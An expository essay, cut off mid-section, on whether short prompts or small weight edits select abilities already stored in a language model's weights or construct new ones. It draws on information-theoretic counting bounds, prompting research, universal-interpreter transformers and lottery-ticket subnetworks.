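# Selection versus construction: what a short trigger can and cannot bring about in a trained model

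## What the claim says

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, adds one of them to the end, and repeats this with the longer text. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use. The text a person supplies is called the prompt. Two people who give the same model different prompts are therefore using the same weights, yet a few words in a prompt can change the language, form and quality of everything the model produces for thousands of words afterwards.

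One argument is that a few words cannot contain a whole way of answering, so they must select something that training already put into the weights. If so, a model that does something new after a short phrase already had the means to do it.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested prompts for translating French with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence did poorly. When it failed, GPT-3 mostly wrote another French sentence instead of a translation, which is one way such a text could continue. A plainer prompt did much better. It put the label "French:" in front of the sentence and the label "English:" on the line below, with nothing after it. The labels contain no French vocabulary and no grammar, but they raised the model's BLEU score, which measures the overlap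 between a machine's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of the two versions of GPT-3 they tested scored 18.7 with OpenAI's own prompt format and 33.3 with the two labels, and the smaller version went from 15.9 to 23.5.

### How much a trigger can hold

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called its vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and gives an estimate of about 1.25 tokens per word. A bit is the information in one choice between two options, so *n* bits can single out one item from a list of 2ⁿ.

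These two definitions are enough to bound how much information a short prompt can carry. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The one published by OpenEuroLLM, a European project for open language models, has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives the same size for another tokenizer, Tekken. With either vocabulary, 17 bits are enough to identify any token, so ten tokens, or about eight English words, carry at most 170 bits.

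The choice of vocabulary has little effect on how much information a short trigger can hold. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, or 15 and about 17.6 bits per token. Ten tokens therefore hold between 150 and about 176 bits.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. At 16 bits per weight, a common storage format, the 8-billion-weight model takes up 128 billion bits, roughly 750 million times as many as a ten-token prompt.

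Both figures are upper limits. Storage size measures how much a set of weights could hold, and nobody supposes that training fills every bit with something useful. Most ten-token strings are gibberish, so a sensible phrase carries well under 170 bits. A phrase that short can spell out almost no behaviours in full, but it can still identify one of a great many. There are about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ ten-token strings, far more than enough to give every behaviour that anyone will ever want from a model its own label.

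The count applies to short hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt, which consists of tuned numbers fed straight into the model, can carry far more information per position. Longer prompts can also carry more. The Ministral models accept up to 256,000 tokens at once, which allows for more than four million bits, enough for a manual or a small program. The argument that a prompt is too short to bring anything new does not apply to an input of that size.

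### Selection and construction

The claim is that when a short trigger makes a trained model behave very differently, the trigger is too short to contain the new behaviour, so it must be selecting a mechanism that the weights already encode.

Here, a trigger is a short input, or a very small edit to the model itself, that greatly changes the model's behaviour. A behaviour is a mapping from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs, over some stated range of inputs. For example, translating French into English is a behaviour, and a single translated sentence is an instance of it. A mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces the behaviour.

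Selection produces a behaviour by picking out a mechanism that the weights already encode. Construction produces it by assembling a mechanism that the weights did not encode, using information in the input, further computation, or material from outside. The two French labels look like selection. Suppose instead that a prompt sets out the rules of a newly invented card game and asks the model to play a hand. The weights supply the ability to read English and perhaps a general habit of following rules, but the rules of this game come from the prompt, so this case involves a good deal of construction. The prompt is also much longer.

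Most real uses mix selection and construction. The claim concerns cases where a short input produces a large change, so something other than the input must account for nearly all the detail.

### A jukebox and a fly

The idea is older than language models. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks where the information in a message resides, and one of his examples is a jukebox. A customer presses a pair of buttons and a song plays, but the song was not in the buttons. Hofstadter calls the buttons "mere triggers" and says the jukebox "supplies meaning concealed inside itself" (in the chapter that opens under the heading *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*).

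Choosing one of 200 songs on a jukebox takes less than 8 bits of information, while three minutes of music at compact-disc quality take about 250 million. The proportions are similar for a prompt. The buttons only select a song already in the jukebox, which also contains the motor, needle and loudspeaker needed to play it. No combination of buttons will play a song that nobody put in.

Hofstadter contrasts the jukebox with a record player, where the input contains the music. One reason he gives is that a listener could match stretches of the groove to stretches of the music, however short. A similar comparison works as a rough check on prompts. In the invented card game, a reader can point to the line in the prompt that accounts for a particular move. In the French case, no part of "English:" corresponds to any word of the translation.

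Unlike a jukebox, which stores finished songs, a model does not store finished translations of sentences that nobody has written yet. An organ is a closer parallel because it has to grow. *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene* (Halder, Callaerts and Gehring, 1995) reports an experiment on *eyeless*, a fruit-fly gene named for the reduced or missing eyes of flies in which it is defective. The gene codes for a protein that turns other genes on and off. In a normal larva, *eyeless* is inactive in the patches of tissue that will become wings, legs and antennae. The experimenters bred flies in which a yeast protein switched the gene on there.

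Eyes grew there, and in the strain the paper describes most fully, every fly raised at 25°C had extra eye structures on the wings, all six legs, the antennae and the halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. Sections through the extra eyes showed the full range of cell types in their usual arrangement. Barinaga (1995), in *Focusing on the eyeless Gene*, a news report in the same issue of *Science*, notes that biologists who push tissue down the wrong path usually get a stray protein or a partial structure, but here they got whole organs, as many as 14 on one fly.

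The switch determined, in effect, that an eye would form at that place and time, but the fly supplied the process for building it. Halder and colleagues estimated that more than 2,500 genes take part in that process. They based the estimate on a genome of at least 17,000 genes and on the share of sampled gene-activity markers that were active in the developing eye, about 15 percent.

Their control with a mouse gene is evidence that the gene does not contain the design of the eye. When they switched on the mouse's version of the gene in the fly, the flies again grew extra eyes, and these were compound fly eyes with no trace of a mouse's. Gehring (2002), in *The genetic control of eye development and its implications*, explained that the experiment had exchanged only the master switch, and the other 2,000 or so genes came from the fly. He added that nothing about eyes requires this particular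 protein. A protein of its kind can control any gene that has the right docking site, so the link between switch and organ is an accident of evolutionary history.

The term "master switch" makes eye formation sound too easy to trigger. *Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia* reports switching on eye-determining genes, singly and in combination, under 219 different controls. Out of 5,037 genetic combinations, 89 gave adult flies with extra compound eyes. Some of the others killed the fly before adulthood, but the main finding was that only certain groups of cells can respond at all. The genes also don't act in a simple sequence. Gehring describes genes further down that feed back on *eyeless*, and *Teashirt and C-Terminal Binding Protein Interact to Regulate Drosophila Eye Development* describes a network of regulators. If anything, these results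 support the general picture, because the same switch does nothing in tissue that is not ready for it, so the outcome depends in large part on the state of the tissue.

In both examples, an observer can check what was there before the trigger. A mechanic can open the jukebox and find the record. A fly has two eyes on its head before anyone alters its wings, which shows that it can make eyes. With a language model, an observer often has only the new behaviour, and must infer from it what the model already contained.

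In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When moving a computer mouse moves the cursor, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The triggering cause explains why the cursor moved at that moment, while the structuring causes explain why moving the mouse had that result rather than another. In these terms, a prompt is a triggering cause and training is a structuring cause. The distinction doesn't rule out a trigger that does both, since a click of the same mouse can install a new program that changes what the next click can do.

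### Task location

Reynolds and McDonell were early to apply the idea explicitly to language models. They wrote about few-shot prompting, the practice of putting a few solved examples in the prompt ahead of the real question. They argued that the main function of the examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", and that often the model does not learn the task while reading them. This challenged the usual account. GPT-3 did better with examples than without, and the paper that introduced it had called such models "few-shot learners", which suggests that they pick up the task from the prompt.

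Their reasoning about translation is an informal version of the counting argument. A few pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from the weights, and the examples can do little more than show which task the user wants. If so, a much shorter cue should work as well. They called this cue a signifier, a pattern that "keys the intended behavior". It may be the name of a task, a layout like the two labels, or a person. Asking for Gandhi's answer to a moral question, for example, invokes in one word a set of attitudes that would take paragraphs to describe.

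The figures mostly support them. On the larger version of GPT-3, the two labels with no examples scored 33.3, while OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. On the smaller version the labels scored lower, 23.5 against 25.1, although the paper doesn't limit its claim to the larger version. Adding one example to the labels lowered the larger version's score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to continue the example as if it were part of a story. With ten examples the score was 33.4, almost the same as with none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the examples were teaching French.

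The highest score in their comparison, however, is still the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported with 64 examples, and they could not rerun that test. They suspected that prompts without examples lose mainly on sentences where the model never attempts a translation. They proposed scoring those sentences separately but did not do so. They therefore cannot tell from their data whether the last few points come from locating the task better or from some actual learning. They also examined only translation in detail, which is about the most favourable task they could have picked, since GPT-3 had clearly been trained on a lot of French.

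In another example, Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x × x, asked for f(f(3)), and added the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81. The added sentence triggered step-by-step work but did not guarantee correct arithmetic. Reynolds and McDonell count this kind of prompt as a signifier too, for procedures that the model already knows. But they also point out that written steps serve as scratch paper and let the model do more computation than it can fit into a single token. An intermediate result that the model works out and then uses was not already stored in its weights.

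The claim leaves three questions open. The first is what the trigger's small number of bits proves. Ten tokens are too few to spell out French, but if a system can follow any instruction, a short one might still describe something new. The second is what "already in the weights" means. The idea is clear enough for a jukebox, but much less clear for a few billion numbers that nobody can read off. The third is what running time and outside information add when a model works at length from its own notes, consults other sources, or builds on its earlier results over many rounds.

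## The counting argument, premise by premise

The claim that a short trigger must be selecting something rests on a counting argument:

1. While its weights stay fixed, a model is a fixed function. The same trigger followed by the same input always gives the same output, or the same probabilities over outputs.
2. A trigger of *n* bits can take at most 2ⁿ different values.
3. Over any sizeable range of inputs, there are far more than 2ⁿ possible behaviours.
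4. Therefore almost every possible behaviour has no trigger of that length.

A fixed model has only one behaviour for each trigger, so two different behaviours cannot share a trigger. There are 2ⁿ triggers of *n* bits, so by the pigeonhole principle at most 2ⁿ behaviours can have one. If *B* behaviours are possible, the fraction that these triggers can produce is at most 2ⁿ/*B*. The proof does not depend on how the model works, how large it is or what it learned in training.

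Models usually pick each token at random, using the probabilities they compute, so one trigger can lead to different texts on different runs. The argument still holds because one trigger fixes one set of probabilities. But a person who runs the model 1,000 times and keeps the best result contributes up to 10 bits through that choice, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Follow-up messages and web pages that the model looks up also add bits. The count applies to a closed system, and the trigger has to include everything that anyone sends.

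The same count applies to small edits to the model. Changing one weight in an 8-billion-weight model takes about 33 bits to specify which weight and, at 16 bits per weight, 16 more to specify its new value. The total is about 49 bits, which is less than three ordinary tokens can carry.

Whether behaviours outnumber triggers depends on how many inputs are considered. For 100 yes/no questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, fewer than the 2¹⁷⁰ possible ten-token triggers, so a ten-token trigger is long enough to specify every answer. At 171 questions behaviours outnumber triggers, and each further question doubles the number of behaviours.

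### A thousand yes/no questions

If a behaviour is a complete table of answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁰¹. With ten-token triggers, a given model can produce at most 2¹⁷⁰ of them. That is at most one table in 2⁸³⁰, a number with 250 digits.

A model that gets most of the answers right would often be good enough, so the bound should allow for errors. Suppose a trigger makes the model produce a table in which a share *e* of the answers are wrong. Someone who had the model, the trigger and a list of the mistakes could rebuild the right table exactly. Singling out one table among all of them takes 1,000 bits, so for a typical table the trigger and the list together must come to about 1,000 bits. With *N* questions the list takes about *N* × H(*e*) bits, where

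H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

and the trigger has to supply the rest:

*n* ≥ *N* × (1 − H(*e*))

For error rates *e* up to one half, 1 − H(*e*) is the rate-distortion function of a fair coin, the smallest number of bits per flip needed to reproduce a long series of flips with a fraction *e* of them wrong.

With 170 bits for 1,000 questions, H(*e*) must be at least 0.83, which means an error rate of at least 26 percent. A ten-token trigger can therefore reach at most about 74 percent accuracy on a typical table, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fewer than one table in 400,000 has a ten-token trigger that gets 75 percent of the answers right.

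| Accuracy on a typical table of 1,000 answers | Bits the trigger needs, at least | Tokens at 17 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 2 |
| 70% | 119 | 7 |
| 80% | 278 | 17 |
| 90% | 531 | 32 |
| 95% | 714 | 42 |
| 99% | 919 | 55 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 59 |

A real model would score below 74 percent on random tables. If the trigger listed 170 of the answers and the model guessed the other 830, it would get about 585 of the 1,000 right. To reach 74 percent, the weights would have to encode about 2¹⁷⁰ tables, spread evenly among all the possible ones, so that the trigger could select the one closest to the target. Nobody trains a language model to do that.

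W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, set out the same arithmetic in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator meant to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Variety, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. In the example, the wanted table is the disturbance, the trigger is the response, and the pattern of mistakes is the outcome. The mistakes therefore have at least 1,000 minus 170, or 830, bits of variety. For there to be that many patterns, some must include mistakes in at least 26 percent of the answers, the same error rate as before.

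### The bound as a description length

The count shows that most behaviours lack a short trigger, but not which ones. A version of the argument that uses description length applies to individual behaviours. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or *K*, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The conditional description length *K*(*b* | *W*) is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a behaviour *b* when given the weights *W*.

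Suppose a trigger makes the model show behaviour *b*. Then a program can produce *b* by putting the trigger in front of each input and running the model. That program consists of the trigger and a fixed piece of code, so

*K*(*b* | *W*) ≤ length of the trigger + *c*

where *c* is the length of the code that runs the model, which is the same for every trigger. If *b* needs a million bits beyond what the weights supply, no short phrase will bring it about.

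The constant matters when the table is small. Even a compact program for running a language model takes thousands of bits, more than the whole table of 1,000 answers. For a table of that size, the inequality rules out almost nothing unless "run this model" counts as a single command. The pigeonhole version has no such constant.

The inequality also makes a short description necessary for a short trigger, but not sufficient. For example, "Give the opposite of your usual answer" is a short description of a behaviour once the weights are given, but a particular model may have no prompt that reliably gets it to do this.

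### What Yu and colleagues proved about transformers

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a version of the bound for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They studied how much one hard prompt, placed before every query, can help a transformer whose weights stay fixed.

They measure the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model writes one particular reference answer. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write that answer word for word, and about 0.69 if the probability is one half. They add up the loss token by token, scoring each token as though the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly. Any probability the model gives to a different but equally good answer does not lower the loss.

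Yu and colleagues' counting bound (Proposition 5.6) compares the number of prompts with the number of answers. The probabilities of all answers to a query add up to one, so no prompt can give more than two answers a probability of one half or more. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, ten-token prompts can therefore raise at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token answers to that level. They state the result for prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's. Past a certain answer length, which does not depend on the transformer, there is always an answer that no such prompt can make that likely. The same is true if the prompt is always, for example, nine tenths as long as the answer. The bound is as firm as the pigeonhole proof and has the same weakness, since nearly all the unreachable answers are gibberish.

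Theorem 5.4 in the same paper depends on attention, the operation by which a transformer predicts each token from weighted averages over the tokens before it. In a fixed transformer, no token can outweigh another by more than a fixed factor, so the influence of ten prompt tokens shrinks as the answer gets longer. For a long enough answer, the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that if a transformer fails at a task with long answers, a short prompt will not make it succeed.

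The theorem is asymptotic, meaning it holds for answers beyond some length. That length depends on the transformer, and the paper gives no figure for any real model. The constant in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the numbers inside the network and builds up from layer to layer, so the threshold could be far longer than any text a model will ever write.

A small change in average loss can also accompany a very large change in behaviour. Suppose a model starts its answer in French one time in a thousand without a prompt, and nearly always with it. After the first few French words, the model continues in French either way. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the prompt lowers the loss on a 1,000-token French answer by only about 0.007 per token, even though the model now answers in French about a thousand times as often. The theorem is therefore consistent with a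 trigger that changes everything a model writes, as long as the change happens early and the later text follows from the earlier text.

A longer prompt can carry more bits, but Theorem 5.7 sets a limit there too. When the prompt is much longer than the query and the answer, the query has little influence, so the model gives almost the same probability to a given answer for any two queries that have the same length and end in the same token. If *N* such queries each need a different long answer, the average loss cannot fall much below ln *N*, the loss from guessing uniformly among the *N* answers. This result is also asymptotic, and its constants again depend on the transformer, but it suggests that a fixed model cannot use every bit of a very long prompt.

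Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment, testing four models of roughly 7 to 120 billion weights on 90 problems from the AIME, a competition for American school students. The models solved 12, 19, 30 and 59 problems, with or without the short prompt "Please provide a strict proof step by step". A hint that condensed the solution to about a tenth of its length raised the scores to 42, 72, 75 and 84. When the prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems at once, the scores fell back to 30, 61, 59 and 77, partly because the models applied ideas from the wrong problem.

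The hints fit the counting argument because they add information about the answers. The result for the short prompt is weaker evidence because the researchers tried only one phrase, and some of these models probably write out their steps without being told. The scores with and without the phrase also match exactly when each model gets ten attempts per problem, which is closer than random sampling would normally produce. Yu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

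Other theorists have proved that prompting is universal in various senses, for example that a suitable prompt can make a transformer carry out any computation. Yu and colleagues see no contradiction, because those proofs use either soft prompts or a transformer built for the purpose. The counting bound hardly depends on this distinction, since even a universal transformer has only 2¹⁷⁰ ten-token prompts.

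The paper also has a positive result (Proposition 5.1). If the designer knows the queries in advance, there is a transformer that can be prompted to give any set of answers up to a fixed length. The prompt is allowed to be about as long as all the answers combined, so it can supply the answers, much as the record supplies the music in Hofstadter's record player example.

A trigger may also exist that nobody can find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer has a prompt of reasonable length that reaches a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

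### Prompts as a narrow channel

Bits in a prompt help only if they tell the model what the user wants. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat prompting as communication through a channel of limited capacity. A user has one of *K* tasks in mind and writes a prompt, the system interprets it, and only *B* bits of information about the task get through. Their theorem assumes that the tasks are equally likely and that no single way of responding suits any two of them. It then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that the system must mistake the task in at least a share

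1 − (*B* + 1) / log₂ *K*

of cases. Each mistake has some minimum cost, so the average error has a floor that neither a larger model nor more data can remove. With 1,024 tasks and 4 bits getting through, the system picks the wrong task at least half the time.

One of their examples is a patient who describes pain on a ten-point scale. Severity varies continuously, but the scale has only ten values, so patients who need slightly different doses give the same number. At best, any system can aim for the middle of the range that each number covers.

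If a ten-token prompt conveyed all of its 170 bits, this floor would appear only with more than 2¹⁷¹ tasks, which is longer than any real task list. The shortage of information that Mguni and colleagues describe comes mostly from vague wording and from parts of the prompt that the system drops or rewrites. This shortage explains why a short prompt often gets the wrong behaviour, but it has little bearing on whether the right behaviour is available. Mguni and colleagues also prove a separate floor for cases where safety rules forbid the output the user wants. Even a perfectly clear prompt does not help in those cases.

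Mguni and colleagues also write that the context "selects among these biases, rather than defining them", where the biases are the system's built-in tendencies. This statement, which resembles the selection claim, describes how they set up their model of prompting, and none of their theorems tests it. Their negative result shows that some families of tasks defeat any such system, but they do not claim that every family does.

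### Arbitrary behaviours and useful ones

These bounds all concern arbitrary behaviours or families of tasks chosen to be hard, but people usually apply the counting argument to one particular behaviour, such as translating French or writing a proof. The fact that almost no behaviour has a short trigger doesn't by itself imply that this particular behaviour must have been stored in the weights.

Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answer tables are noise that nobody would ever ask for. People want few enough behaviours that short triggers could label them all. If ten billion people each asked for a new behaviour every second for a century, 65 bits, or four tokens, would be enough to number every request. The counting argument therefore cannot rule out a model that has a four-token trigger for every behaviour anyone will ever request. Whether a real model comes close to this depends on what it learned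 in training.

Useful behaviours are also structured, so many of them have short descriptions. Suppose the 1,000 questions ask whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is prime. The table of answers has 1,000 entries, but a program of a few lines can fill it in. If a model answers correctly after a short trigger, it might do so in at least three ways, all of which satisfy the counting bound. It may have memorised a list of primes. It may have learned to test each number for divisors. Or it may have learned nothing about primes but be able to follow definitions, and the trigger contains the instruction to answer yes if a number above 1 has no divisors except 1 and itself. That definition fits into a couple of dozen tokens. In this last case, the trigger does contain what is specific to the behaviour, and the model works out the rest as it runs.

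The bound limits how many different behaviors triggers of a given length can bring about in a model. Each behavior may already be stored whole in the model, or the model may assemble it in response to the trigger from parts that other behaviors also use. We can't tell which is true from the number of behaviors alone.

The count supports a stronger conclusion when the behaviour has no short description. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and publishes the results, and a model trained later gets 95 percent of them right after a ten-token trigger. If the weights had been fixed before the flips, the chance that even one ten-token trigger would do this well would be less than one in 2⁵⁴³. The trigger can hold only a small part of the information about the flips, so some of it must have reached the weights. In general, if a behaviour takes far more bits to describe than the trigger holds,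 the rest of the information must come from the weights or the code that runs the model.

Translation from French is probably like this. Tens of thousands of French words and their meanings do not follow from any short rule, so, as Reynolds and McDonell argued, they must come from the weights. The weights may hold a finished translator, but they could also hold the same information as a dictionary, some grammar and a general skill at rewriting text, which the model combines only when prompted to translate.

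It is hard to be sure that a behaviour has no short description, because no general method can compute description lengths. Compressing a table well proves that it has a short description, but failing to compress it may only mean that nobody has spotted the rule. The first 1,000 binary digits of pi look like coin flips, but a short program can print them. Someone who did not recognise those digits might see a model produce them after a brief prompt and conclude that it had memorised them, when it could just as well have calculated them.

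Because there are so few short prompts, one that works on many examples is very unlikely to have fitted them by chance. Yu and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee about new cases. For ten-token prompts and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, their formula implies that about 100,000 random examples are enough to be 95 percent confident that a prompt's success rate on them is within ten percentage points of its success rate on new cases from the same source. A short prompt that passes such a test succeeds because of something general in the model, which could be a stored skill or an ability to work the answers out.

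## When a mechanism counts as already in the weights

The word "contained" needs a clear definition, because people often say that a model's weights already "contained" a complicated behaviour when a short trigger brings it about. If the definition is loose enough, almost anything can be said to contain any behaviour.

In a 1941 story, Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Each page has 40 lines of 80 characters, drawn from a set of 25, so each book is a string of 1,312,000 characters and there are 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books. The library therefore contains a good French translation of any English book of suitable length, and a correct proof of any theorem that can be proved in 410 pages. A reader who takes down such a book has only selected it, because it was already there.

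But the reader needs the book's shelf mark to fetch it. With that many books, a typical mark takes about 6.1 million bits, as many as writing out the book character by character. The pigeonhole bound applies here too, so hardly any book can have a much shorter mark. A librarian could give one book the mark "1", but the catalogue would then need an entry spelling out the text that "1" stands for. Numbering readable English first would shorten the marks of novels a good deal, but only by about as much as a compression program could shorten the novels themselves.

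The whole Library of Babel can be described in one sentence. Jonathan Basile put a version of it online in 2015 without storing any books. An algorithm computes each page's text from its address, so whatever distinguishes one page from another comes from the address.

Raymond Queneau's 1961 book of ten sonnets is a useful contrast. Each line is on its own strip of card, and the sonnets share the same rhymes, so a reader can combine any first line with any second line and so on. This gives 10¹⁴ poems, most of which nobody has ever read. Fourteen digits, or about 47 bits, are enough to pick out one of them, far fewer than a compressed sonnet takes up. The rest of the information is in the 140 lines that Queneau wrote.

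The two cases suggest a test that compares the length of the address with the length of the content. For a behaviour *b* and weights *W*, the content has length *K*(*b*) and the address has length *K*(*b* | *W*). If the two lengths are about equal, the weights contribute nothing in particular to *b*, but if the address is much shorter, the weights supply the rest of the information.

### A transformer that can run any program

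A universal interpreter is a fixed system that can run any program given to it as input. An ordinary computer is one, apart from its limited memory. It "contains" every program in the way that Borges's library of all possible texts contains every book.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a transformer can be a universal interpreter too. They constructed one transformer, with a fixed and finite set of weights, that can be prompted to compute any computable function, meaning any rule for turning inputs into outputs that some computer program can carry out. Each function has a prompt that works for every input, however long.

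The prompt is a program for a simple machine, which has two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a reading head on each. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what is under a head, or halt. This is enough to compute anything that any computer can. Most instructions take one token. A jump takes several, because its distance is written as a row of plus or minus tokens, one for each instruction it crosses. The scheme uses only 23 different tokens. One of the paper's examples, a program that checks whether brackets match, has a few dozen instructions.

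After the prompt, the transformer writes a chain of thought (intermediate text before the answer) that logs the machine's steps. The transformer has no tapes, but it can work out from the log where each head is and what the cell under it holds, which determines the next step. The input also takes the form of log entries, as though the machine had just written it onto a tape. When the program halts, the transformer copies out the answer after a special marker.

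A computation that takes *t* steps on a standard theoretical machine needs only on the order of *t* log *t* tokens of written intermediate steps. These steps are essential, because transformers that must answer without them cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

In Qiu and colleagues' setup, the prompt contains the program for a function, and the transformer supplies only the ability to run it. They point out that the transformer cannot have memorised all computable functions, since there are infinitely many and its weights are finite. The prompt cannot list the answers either, since there can be infinitely many inputs.

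By the test of address and content, then, this transformer contains almost nothing. A ten-token prompt drawn from its 23 possible tokens carries about 45 bits, and the markers that must open and close every program take up two of the ten positions. A prompt that made it translate French would have to include a dictionary. One could make it behave exactly like the 8-billion-weight Ministral model by putting that model's 128 billion bits of weights into the prompt, but without compression this would take at least 28 billion tokens.

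There is a general reason for this. A program can always begin by spelling out the weights and then go on as if they had come free, so

*K*(*b*) ≤ *K*(*b* | *W*) + *K*(*W*) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant. No system can shorten the description of a behaviour by more than the length of its own description, give or take that constant. A universal interpreter can have a very short description, so it cannot save much on anything.

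Qiu and colleagues built their transformer by hand, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic and an idealised form of attention that uses only the best-matching tokens. The proof therefore gives little evidence about how reliably a trained model could follow a long program. Trained models do follow instructions, however, and they have many concepts to draw on when they do. The definition of a prime number is short in English because the reader already knows what "divisor" means, whereas on the two-tape machine someone would have to program division first.

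### Networks hidden in random numbers

A network with random weights raises the same problem in a form closer to real models. Setting a weight in a neural network to zero removes the connection it sits on. A mask specifies which connections to keep, and those connections form a subnetwork. A network with *N* weights has 2ᴺ masks, so a large random network has an enormous number of subnetworks, and some may happen to do something useful.

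Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for such subnetworks in an image-recognition network with 69 million random weights. They gave every weight a score, kept the 30 percent of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and set the others to zero. They then trained the scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the weights themselves. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3 percent of test images correctly. An ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights had the same accuracy. The full 69-million-weight network reached 78.1 percent with ordinary training.

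The mask needed to make the network recognise photographs is long, which is a reason to doubt that the ability was there all along, even though nobody changed any of the random weights. Specifying which 20.6 million of the 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, or about three bits for each weight kept. A prompt containing that much information would be more than three million ordinary tokens long.

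A shorter mask might have worked equally well, so the 61 million bits are an upper limit on what the task needs. Even so, the random weights did not supply the knowledge. Software normally generates such weights from a short starting number, so a program of modest length can reproduce all 69 million. By the inequality above, the weights can save no more bits on any task than that program contains. The information about photographs came from the labelled photographs, by way of the scores.

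Ramanujan and colleagues' argument for expecting a good subnetwork leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a random subnetwork has some tiny chance *q* of being good enough. A large enough network has far more than 1/*q* subnetworks, so at least one is almost certainly good. But searching them in a fixed order typically takes about 1/*q* tries, and writing down the position of the first good one takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits, so content that is less likely to turn up by luck needs a longer address. If *q* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the address is about 1,000 bits long.

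Theorists have since proved that good subnetworks exist under fairly general conditions. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) considered target networks of a common type with weights below a certain size. They showed that, for any such target, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide almost certainly contains a subnetwork that gives nearly the same output on every input in a bounded range. They describe pruning (removing connections) as fundamentally as strong as training the weights. They also showed that finding the best subnetwork is computationally hard in general, so a good subnetwork can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it.

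*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced the size of the random network that the proof needs. It approximates each target weight with the sum of a subset of random numbers. Because a set of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, a few dozen numbers are enough for high precision. One random network, wider than the target by only a logarithmic factor, can then approximate every network of the target's size, each with a different mask.

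A network that can be masked to match any other network of a given size does not already contain any particular one of them. Pensia and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction, using the same kind of counting as the pigeonhole argument. There must be at least as many masks as distinguishable targets, so a mask needs roughly as many bits as a description of the target.

In one of their experiments the mask was even longer than that. They imitated a digit-recognition network with 397,000 weights by replacing each weight with the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers, and kept its accuracy of 97.19 percent. Recording which numbers to include takes one bit per number, or about 21 bits per weight. They required each sum to be within 0.01 of its weight, and writing down a number between −1 and 1 to that accuracy takes fewer than 7 bits. Most of the sums were closer than required,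 but sending the weights themselves would still have taken fewer bits. The search for the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

### Measuring what the weights contribute

Most language models are trained in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict a vast amount of text, and post-training uses much less data to make it answer questions and follow instructions. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. This is the selection claim applied to post-training instead of a prompt.

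*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the two sides were measuring different things and nobody had defined what counts as knowledge already in the model. Supporters of the hypothesis noted that 1,000 examples can make a pre-trained model follow instructions well, that training a small fraction of the weights is enough, or that a careful prompt works without any training. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep rising with further training, so a model must be gaining more than a format.

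Their definition is a version of the test of address and content. A task *T* consists of a range of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the answers. They define three quantities:

- *C*(*T* at score *d*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least *d* on the task.
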